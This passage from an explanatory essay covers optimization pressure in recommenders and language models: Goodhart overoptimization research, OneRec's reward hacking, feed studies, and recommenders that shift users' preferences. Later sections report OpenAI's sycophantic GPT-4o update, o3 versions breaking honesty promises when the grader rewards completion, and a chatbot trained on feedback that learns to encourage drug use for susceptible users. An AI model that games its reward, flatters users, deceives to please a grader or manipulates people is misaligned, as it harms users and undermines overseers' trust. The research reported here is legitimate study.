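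| A language model's first draft | the same model | 0 |
| A readable 500-token answer | random tokens | about 6,800 |
| Reliable solution to a problem solved in 10% of attempts | a single attempt | at most 3.3 |

### From one request to a day of requests

Recommenders make such choices very often. Kuaishou's traffic can exceed 400,000 requests a second, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*. Some requests don't lead to a new selection, because the system stores videos it returned but the user didn't see, and shows them when traffic is heavy. OneRec first replaced this use of stored videos, which handled about a quarter of all requests. Yang and colleagues report that Kuaishou's newer serving system peaks at 60,000 requests a second, and that its traffic ranges from about 5,000 to 50,000 requests a second over a representative day.

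If Kuaishou as a whole averages half its peak of 400,000 requests a second, it handles 17 billion requests a day, or 43 for each of its 400 million daily users. Meta's account of its Adaptive Ranking Model gives no request count. If three billion people each triggered 20 requests for advertisements a day, Meta would handle 60 billion a day, or about 700,000 a second.

Among language model products, Cursor reported 400 million Tab requests a day in 2025, or about 4,600 a second. If we assume a general chatbot received 3 billion messages a day, it would average about 35,000 a second. Kuaishou would receive far more requests than either, but the comparison is less clear in smaller units. At 500 tokens per answer, the chatbot would choose about 17 million tokens a second. Kuaishou would compare about 100 million candidate videos a second if every request involved 512 candidates.

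Each request is a separate search that picks one video out of 512, which takes 9 bits of selection no matter how many requests the system handles. Adding those bits across 17 billion requests gives about 150 billion bits a day. The sum is mathematically valid, because the probabilities of independent events multiply and their logarithms add, but it describes the joint outcome in which every request returns the best of its 512 videos. If all of the day's nearly 9 trillion candidates went into one choice, selecting the best would take only 43 bits.

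Yudkowsky also points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, only had to build it once, while the machine has to optimize every game separately. Measuring bits per second doesn't solve the problem either. In *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 discussion of the essay, a reader objected that such a measure would be proportional to clock speed, and that a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent if it runs a billion times faster.

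Bits from separate choices add up to strong selection when all the choices serve one result. Suppose a programming agent picks the best of eight possible next steps, 20 times in a row. It looks at only 160 options, but by the best-of-n formula each choice adds at most 1.7 bits, so the finished program could be as much as 35 bits away from what the agent would have written without selection. Getting that far by writing complete programs and keeping the best would take almost 80 billion attempts.

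The agent gets this advantage only if it can judge from each step how the whole program will turn out. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing between blocks of text as a model writes generally gives similar results with a tenth as many samples. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the one in the example, presumably because it's hard to judge an answer from its first few lines.

A feed could combine its choices in the same way if its reward model scored entire sessions. OneRec's reward model scores one video at a time, so 43 good choices for the same person aren't planned together. Their effects can still add up because the choices share the same errors. If the reward model slightly overrates angry videos, that error can influence every feed it helps select.

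### What it costs to serve

Each extra bit of selection takes twice as many candidates. Yang and colleagues timed the step in beam search that chooses which candidates to keep, and found that for 32 requests at once it took 0.62 milliseconds to keep 512 per request and 1.31 milliseconds to keep 1,024. To speed it up, they first keep the top 512 extensions of each partial identifier and then compare only those. This doesn't change the result, because an extension that ranks below 512 others from the same identifier can't be among the overall top 512.

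Such details greatly affect how much hardware a system needs. In the lighter of two models they tested, the last step of generation took 54 milliseconds with general-purpose software and 13.8 with theirs. One serving instance handled about 1,050 requests a second with that 0.2-billion-parameter model and 526 with the 4-billion-parameter OneRec-V2. At those rates, about 57 instances of the lighter model or 114 of the larger one could cover the peak of 60,000 requests a second, with no spare capacity.

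Kuaishou's previous recommender used more than half of its serving resources for communication and storage. The company's newer system, OneRec, had 10.6% of the previous system's operating cost, even though its model does more arithmetic.

Meta has a stricter time limit than a chatbot does because it must return advertisements in less than a second. Its Adaptive Ranking Model, described in March 2026, takes around 100 milliseconds. Meta routes each request to the model it expects to be most effective for the cost, given the person and the situation, so not everyone gets the largest model. Meta credits the new model with 3% more conversions and 5% more clicks per advertisement shown on Instagram, but only "for targeted users".

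Meta also reports an MFU of 35%, which lets us estimate how many chips it saves by sharing work between advertisements. In the earlier example with invented numbers, scoring 100 advertisements took 200 billion FLOP, but would have taken about 10 trillion without sharing. At 700,000 requests a second, Meta would need about 180 of Nvidia's B200 chips with sharing and 8,900 without it. A real fleet would be larger because it has to handle peaks in traffic and run many other models.

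Meta trains its smaller advertising models by distillation, meaning they learn to reproduce GEM's predictions. Meta therefore needs the compute to run GEM in training, but not every time someone opens Instagram. Distillation brings a small model's ranking closer to what people respond to, but bits of selection don't measure this benefit because the model still picks from the same number of candidates.

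The compute needed to serve a chatbot depends heavily on how long it reasons. The small language model from earlier, with 3.3 billion active parameters, would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write 35,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That is slightly less than Meta would use for the hypothetical 700,000 ad requests arriving in the same second. A model with 100 billion active parameters that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer would use about 600 times as much compute as the small model and would need almost 90,000 B200s running at 35% of peak speed.

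## What happens when a measured goal is pushed too hard?

A proxy usually works at first. People tend to spend longer watching videos they enjoy, so a feed that favours long watch times will probably improve. But a video that promises a surprise and delays it until the last second also gets a long watch time, even if the surprise is bad. The harder a system searches for long watch times, the more of these videos it finds. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

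We can't tell from Goodhart's law how much a proxy can be optimized before the results get worse. To find out, researchers have to measure the true goal as well as the proxy, which is expensive if the true goal is people's opinion of each answer.

### A score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label the better answer in each of many pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

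The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for each of two ways of optimizing. In both, d is the square root of the divergence from the original language model, in nats:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score, α is how quickly optimization helps at the start, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

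The table shows the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers compared | Divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/2β. Past that point, more selection makes the answers worse, but even these overoptimized answers are better than unselected ones until d reaches α/β. In this example, that would take about 24 million answers per question.

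Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons had higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much new data helped a lot.

The size of the language model mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but it didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller one did. The comparison covered only those two sizes, both very small by current standards.

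They also found that divergence isn't a fair way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from the original than best-of-n did for the same gain, partly because it can change a model's behaviour in ways that affect neither score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the results. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization.

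### Why the true score can fall

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

Half of the apparent gain is real if the true score and the noise have equal variance, and a tenth is real if the noise has nine times the variance of the true score. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never goes down.

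Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy learns to favour length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at which point extra length no longer helps. A proxy can also learn to reward a trait that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. If well-informed answers happen to be long, padding an answer raises its score without making it better informed.

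Collecting new feedback as the model changes can correct errors that appear only on outputs unlike those in the earlier data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the proxy k times during training adds βd ln k to the final gold score but doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise. This could be an advantage for recommenders, which keep collecting reactions to their latest choices. It is consistent with OneRec-V2 getting better results when it learned from reactions to videos it had recommended. But new clicks can only correct a recommender's predictions of clicks, so they can't show whether clicks were the wrong thing to predict.

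### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score. The gain over the original model then can't exceed:

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more selection helps when data is plentiful and there has been little selection so far, but not when there is too little data to guide it reliably.

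They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Both curves have steeply diminishing returns to data, and a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation.

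The huge volume of recommender feedback therefore seems less decisive. If we count each of OneRec's 18 billion daily examples as a comparison and set p to 1, a day of feedback supports a gain of at most 7.0 standard deviations. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, almost 13,000 times less data, support at most 5.5. The difference is larger if less of the data is relevant to each request. With p at one in 100,000, the limits are 5.1 and 2.6.

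Those limits apply only if the labels reflect the true goal, as they did in both experiments because the gold model supplied them. The proxies erred because they learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that people may also choose answers that merely look good, which their setup can't capture. A recommender trained on billions of watch times can predict watch time extremely well and still pick videos that people regret watching.

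### OneRec's reward and its loopholes

Kuaishou's OneRec is one of the few large recommenders whose engineers have described problems with its reward in detail. They used to combine predicted clicks, likes, watch time and other reactions in a weighted sum, much as X does. The weights were hard to tune by hand and were the same for every user. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, they replaced the sum with a neural network that has a separate branch for each reaction and a final layer that combines the branches into a single score, called the P-score. The combination can differ between users, but engineers still decide how much each reaction counts in training.

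In reinforcement learning, GRPO turns each video's P-score into an advantage relative to its group. If the group's average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a video that scores 0.30 gets an advantage of +2 and one that scores 0.15 gets −1. Training makes the first video more likely and the second less likely. The updates for low-scoring videos could become so large that training broke down, so the engineers limit how much a change in a video's probability can magnify its update, a method they call early-clipped GRPO.

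OneRec represents each video as a combination of three tokens, and there are far more possible combinations than videos. Before reinforcement learning, the model produced mostly valid combinations, but afterwards more than half of its outputs matched no video. The engineers think this is because pushing down the probability of low-scoring videos moved nearly all of the probability to whichever combination was already most likely, leaving other valid combinations about as unlikely as invalid ones.

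The engineers added a format reward for valid outputs. In one version, they checked only the five most likely of 128 outputs. Those five were soon all valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid outputs only where the engineers were checking. When they checked five random outputs instead, overall validity rose to 95% and time spent in the app rose by 0.13%.

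In another test, the engineers used a single reward, the predicted chance that someone would properly view a video, to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They compared training on videos generated by the original model with training on videos generated by the current one. The second method raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but time in the app by only about 0.04%, below the 0.1% that Kuaishou considers statistically significant. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward and called the result "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its score without achieving what the score was for.

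That concern was one reason why OneRec-V2 moved from a reward model to actual watch times. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares the two approaches on Kuaishou's main app, measuring both against the first OneRec:

| Reward | Time in app | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.27% | +6.6% | +15.5% |
| Actual watch time | +0.30% | +2.4% | +0.9% |
| Both | +0.28% | +7.0% | +8.8% |

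The engineers write that real feedback can avoid reward hacking. It does stop the system from exploiting mistakes in a predicted reward, but watch time is still a proxy, and the table shows the system moving towards whatever the reward measures. Using the reward model, which combines many reactions, produced far more comments, while rewarding watch time produced slightly more time in the app.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

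Kuaishou did not ask users in any of its tests whether they wanted to see the videos. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users this about tweets. In February 2023, before Twitter became X, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used it at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers mixed these in random order with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. For each tweet, participants answered questions about its tone and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

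In the 2023 version of the paper, the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked were angrier than the newest tweets by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. The algorithm did succeed by its own measure, since earlier randomized experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with this kind of ranking.

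Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, ranked by what each person said they wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. It may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's views, which some people would consider a different kind of harm. Nobody used this timeline in practice, so the study couldn't measure whether people would have stayed on the site.

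The participants were paid online workers who used Chrome, and X's algorithm has changed a great deal since 2023. But a newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), also found a gap between the feed and what people say they care about. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or concern for nature, and compared these with the values the users had ranked as important to themselves.

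Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match those people's values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

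Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that didn't, perhaps because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but in X's August 2026 code a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since only 149 participants supplied engagement data, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test.

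### Surveys, retention and hundreds of other goals

Platforms can reply that they optimize for more than clicks, since they also ask users about individual posts, offer "show less" buttons and track whether people come back. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention. If so, platforms can also benefit commercially from giving users what they say they want. But these conclusions are industry experts' judgment rather than published test results, and Milli and colleagues describe current use of such signals as minimal. Survey answers are also scarcer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict.

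Adding goals can fix specific problems, as Kuaishou found with its recommender, OneRec. When its engineers rewarded only predicted viewing, people spent more time in the app but watched about 15% fewer videos. Rewarding the P-score, which combines several reactions, increased both time spent and videos watched. OneRec also tended to promote content farms, accounts that repackage other people's clips. The engineers reduced the P-score of such videos whenever their share rose above a chosen limit. Exposure to viral videos of this kind fell by 9.6%, with no noticeable loss of watch time.

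Retention improved as well. Kuaishou measures it over seven days and treats a change of 0.01% as significant. OneRec raised it by 0.05% on the main app, and OneRec-V2 by a further 0.07%. These were one-week tests, so they provide little evidence about whether people were better off months later. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the system still uses rules to connect short-term reactions with long-term value and doesn't optimize long-term value directly.

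Adding more goals also doesn't protect outcomes that none of the goals cover. When Kuaishou sent all requests in one test group to OneRec-V2, comments on the main app rose by 29%, but views of newly posted videos fell by 45%. The engineers call this a critical challenge, because a platform needs to give new videos a chance. They noticed the drop because they were already measuring those views, and they would have missed a similar effect on something they didn't measure.

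Changing a feed's goal doesn't have to make the feed less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing enjoyment of the platform.

### Language models that please their graders

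Training on real user feedback can also make a language model behave badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

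The ratings were genuine, but people sometimes rate a response highly because it agrees with them. The update had also done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI attributed the problem to the mix of rewards, which a company can get wrong at any level of training compute.

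In the GPT-4o episode, the model learned behaviour that its raters happened to like. A more capable model could also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might stop working once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do.

By July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI had evidence of models acting on what they believed the grader would reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. A model that seeks reward usually behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions, because the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers distinguished between the two by changing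 what the model believed.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

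| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards completion | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would reward. The difference between the copies is more informative than the percentages, because the documents may have led all the models to consider honesty more. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style across 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader more closely when it conflicted with users or developers, but their choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

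These results suggest that more reinforcement learning can change which goal a model pursues, as well as how well it pursues it. More of the same training may not correct the problem, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will keep getting high scores. The results don't show how the public version of o3 behaves, because o3 receives safety training before release.

### Does more pressure mean more harm?

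In these experiments, the effect of pushing a measured goal harder depends on how well the proxy matches the true goal among the options the system actually reaches. The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues illustrates this. With α = 1 and a good proxy (β = 0.05), a system that moves 9 nats from its starting point would raise its true score by 2.55. With the same α and a poor proxy (β = 0.4), a system that moves only 4 nats would gain 0.40 and already be past its peak. If it also moved 9 nats, its true score would be 0.60 below where it started.

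So stronger optimization was better with one proxy and worse with the other. We can't tell from training compute which case we are in, partly because a company can use it in different ways. A larger reward model usually makes the proxy more accurate, which allows more optimization before the true score falls. Using the same FLOP to generate and compare more candidates optimizes the existing proxy more strongly. Using extra compute to predict clicks more accurately doesn't reduce the difference between clicks and what people want.

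The evidence that more pressure causes more harm is also stronger for language models than for recommenders. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of optimization and measured the goal at each step, and Højmark and colleagues compared versions from the same training run. The Twitter study compared one ranking algorithm with no ranking, so it shows that engagement ranking departed from what people said they wanted, but not whether a weaker version would have departed less. Kuaishou varied the number of candidates from 32 to 512, but it measured time in the app and other behaviour, not whether people were glad to have watched.

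## Does training reward a recommender for changing its users?

A recommender's score can rise because it gets better at finding things a person already likes, or because the person changes and becomes easier to please. Someone who becomes a fan of a football team, for example, will click on almost anything about it. Whether training rewards a recommender for causing such a change depends mainly on its horizon, meaning how much of the future counts towards its score.

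A recommender trained only on immediate responses gets no direct reward for changing its users. The loss for each training example depends only on the person's response to that one item. If the item makes the person more interested in similar items, their extra clicks the next week count toward other examples, whose inputs already include the changed history. The earlier recommendation gets no credit for them. Researchers call this kind of training myopic. Training on long-run return does give that credit, because it adds later rewards to the earlier recommendation's score.

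### A two-state example

Suppose a user is either neutral or a fan of item A, and the recommender can show either A or B. The table gives invented click probabilities.

| User's state | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 30% |
| Fan | 50% | 30% |

Everyone starts out neutral. Seeing A once turns a neutral user into a permanent fan, while seeing B changes nothing.

A myopic recommender compares A's 20% with B's 30% and shows B. The user stays neutral, so it shows B every time and gets an average of 3.0 clicks from ten items. A recommender trained on the ten-item total shows A first. It gets 0.1 fewer clicks on that item, but then averages 0.5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7. The myopic model may predict all four numbers in the table correctly and still choose B, because its choice depends only on the user's current row.

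Engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ is the reward from the next item. With γ = 0, training is myopic. With γ = 0.9, showing B forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0, and showing A forever is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.7. In this example, training favours A whenever γ is above one third.

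One video rarely changes anyone for good. If A turns a neutral user into a fan with probability q, showing it pays off when:

γ × q × (value of a fan − value of a neutral user) > 0.1

At γ = 0.9, a fan is worth 5 clicks and a neutral user 3, so q has to exceed 5.6%. At γ = 0.99, the values are 50 and 30, and q only has to exceed 0.5%. A longer horizon can therefore make much weaker influences worth pursuing.

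The calculation is the same whether A is chamber music or a conspiracy theory. A myopic recommender can also change people without being rewarded for it. If neutral users clicked on A 35% of the time, it would show them A and turn them into fans.

### How model selection can bring the incentive back

Myopic training can fail to remove the incentive if something else selects among the trained models. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as its users' interests or the mix of people who use it. They note that such changes can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers avoid the crashes it predicts.

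In the game, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating now but lowers its reward on the next turn by one point. Always cooperating averages zero points per turn, while always defecting averages −0.5. Agents trained with γ = 0 should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. The agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent's training still ignored future rewards, but agents that happened to cooperate benefited from their earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the selection step copied them.

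Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving agents between copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent came next. They call this context swapping. Even then, agents cooperated up to 20% of the time in some settings with small populations.

Setting γ to zero didn't always stop agents from cooperating, even without selection. Agents trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. These agents rarely changed their behaviour, so they mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were higher anyway. As a result, Q-learning overestimated the value of cooperating.

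The researchers also built a toy news recommender with 20 models in each population. They assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users return less often if the top article doesn't interest them. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Compared at equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Context swapping didn't work here. The experiment shows that selection can amplify drift, but it doesn't show how easily real people change, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to change.

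### Recommenders trained on simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement. Their simulated users had preferences that changed over time, and users with certain preferences were easier to engage because they behaved more predictably. The recommender trained on long-run engagement shifted nearly all users towards one such preference. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly.

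The researchers judged these shifts by scoring the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and those they would have developed with a random feed. They used the random feed to approximate how people would change naturally.

| Training | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
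| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had almost no value by their original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. It also cut engagement by 30%, to below the myopic recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it, since they count gains of half a percent as successes.

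A platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also estimated them from simulated click histories. Those estimates overstated the unpenalized long-run recommender's combined score, giving 8.9 instead of 6.3, but that recommender still scored below the penalized one. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, which may not happen in every real setting.

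Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give a precise test for this behaviour in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. By this test, the long-run recommender in the two-state example tampers with users, because it would show B if A couldn't create fans.

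In one experiment, a Q-learning recommender trained on five simulated users, showing each 30 political articles per session from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, seeing the opposing side's articles made partisans more likely to click on their own side's, an assumption based loosely on research into polarization. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of a session finding out a user's politics. It then mostly showed articles from the opposing side for a quarter of the session, and from the user's own side for the remaining half. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users, including some who weren't in its training, but not to the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change.

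This strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude alternative that picked sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though the safer one did about as well. They say their simulation is highly abstract and helps less with understanding how tampering would appear on a real platform.

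### How far ahead deployed recommenders are trained to look

YouTube was an early large-scale user of reinforcement learning for recommendations. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that chose among millions of videos to maximize discounted future rewards, such as clicks and watch time. Its training data came from older recommenders, so the engineers gave more weight to logged choices that the new model was more likely to make than the older ones were.

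An exact correction would also multiply in a weight for every later recommendation. Ten weights of 2 would multiply to 1,024, and a few unusual sessions would dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current choice, so the later rewards depended on what the older systems went on to show. This would make it hard for a recommender to learn a plan that needs several unusual recommendations in a row, such as polarizing users first and satisfying them later. It could still learn to show A in the two-state example, because even a myopic system would show A to fans.

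A recommender can use reinforcement learning and still be myopic. OneRec's reward covers only the response to a single video. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write that OneRec and OxygenREC, another deployed system, learn to agree with a reward model rather than optimize long-term reward. Their own music recommender does optimize a whole session, with a discount factor of 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts about a third as much as one now. They tested it only on recorded data and a model of user behaviour. They also improved its predicted long-run return without retraining it, by simulating how users would respond to different tracks and choosing the track with the best predicted future.

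Other companies do reward later behaviour. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) reports that Kuaishou fully launched a reinforcement learning method to shorten the time between a person's sessions, and that it increased retention and daily users. This reward covers several visits, so it favours any change that brings people back sooner, whether they have found something they value or formed a habit they regret.

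Pinterest uses earlier signals as stand-ins for retention. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that predicted when occasional users would become regular ones. Users who saved images and explored related ones in depth were more likely to become regulars than those who skimmed many topics. Pinterest now trains its models to predict whether users will do some of these things later the same day, and adds the predictions to the ranking score as rewards. In live tests, one of these rewards increased weekly active users by 0.1%. The engineers' evidence that deeper sessions cause people to return sooner is observational, so part of the link may reflect users' existing interest.

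One of Pinterest's rewards explicitly favours broader interests by doubling the training weight of items that a person engages with and that are unlike any of their established interests. The share of weekly users who used Pinterest for at least two purposes rose by 0.18%. Many people would welcome broader interests, but Pinterest is still rewarding a change in its users, because it expects that change to improve retention.

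*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest method, which ranks items by the predicted chance that someone will save them and come back to them, perhaps days later. The method doesn't use reinforcement learning. A prediction model can therefore have a long horizon too, if its labels describe later behaviour.

| System | What earns a reward | Documented horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec | response to a video | one video |
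| Music recommender by Matveev and colleagues (tested offline) | likes and listening time | one session, with γ = 0.9 |
| Pinterest's downstream rewards | later saves, downloads and screenshots | the rest of the session |
| Kuaishou's retention system | shorter gaps between visits | several sessions |

### Launch decisions as an outer loop

A company can select for long-run effects even if its models are myopic. Suppose it tests two versions of the myopic recommender from the two-state example, and one has a quirk that makes it sometimes show A to neutral users. After a month, that version has more fans and more clicks, so the company launches it, without needing to know why it won. The engineers and their A/B tests form an outer loop around the model's training, much like the selection step in population-based training.

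A/B tests usually keep each person in the same group for weeks, so a version that changes its users benefits from the change. Context swapping would pass that benefit to another version. A company could do this by reassigning users every day, but then it couldn't measure retention.

Long tests can also catch harm. Pinterest added a penalty for items that people opened and closed within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. The engineers halved the time limit for those users and retuned the weights, after which retention trends were positive for both groups. Such tests protect users only from changes that make them leave or use the app less.

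Launch decisions are probably a weaker form of selection than the population-based training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, which copies a winning model's exact parameters many times during one run. A launch mostly selects a design or a set of reward weights, and the model then continues to train on new data.

YouTube has now automated much of its outer loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model trained by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward built from what users do within a session. Agents based on Google's Gemini language models propose changes to this system, including new definitions of the reward. They test the proposals on past data, choose which ones to try on live users, and use the results to guide later proposals. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

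The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for the manual process. Picking the best of 100 options is 6.6 bits of selection, compared with 3.3 for the best of ten, but only if the measurements are accurate enough to identify the best option. The gains are close to the limit of what YouTube can detect. One new reward definition raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08%.

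In another case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward using only live results. In two weeks they found a combination that improved both YouTube-wide and local metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. The reward still covers only sessions, but the agents now adjust it to improve metrics that take days or weeks to measure. *CORAL* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an agent repeatedly changes a live recommender and adapts to the measured effects.

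### Chatbots trained on user approval

Language models can learn to manipulate people even with a very short horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

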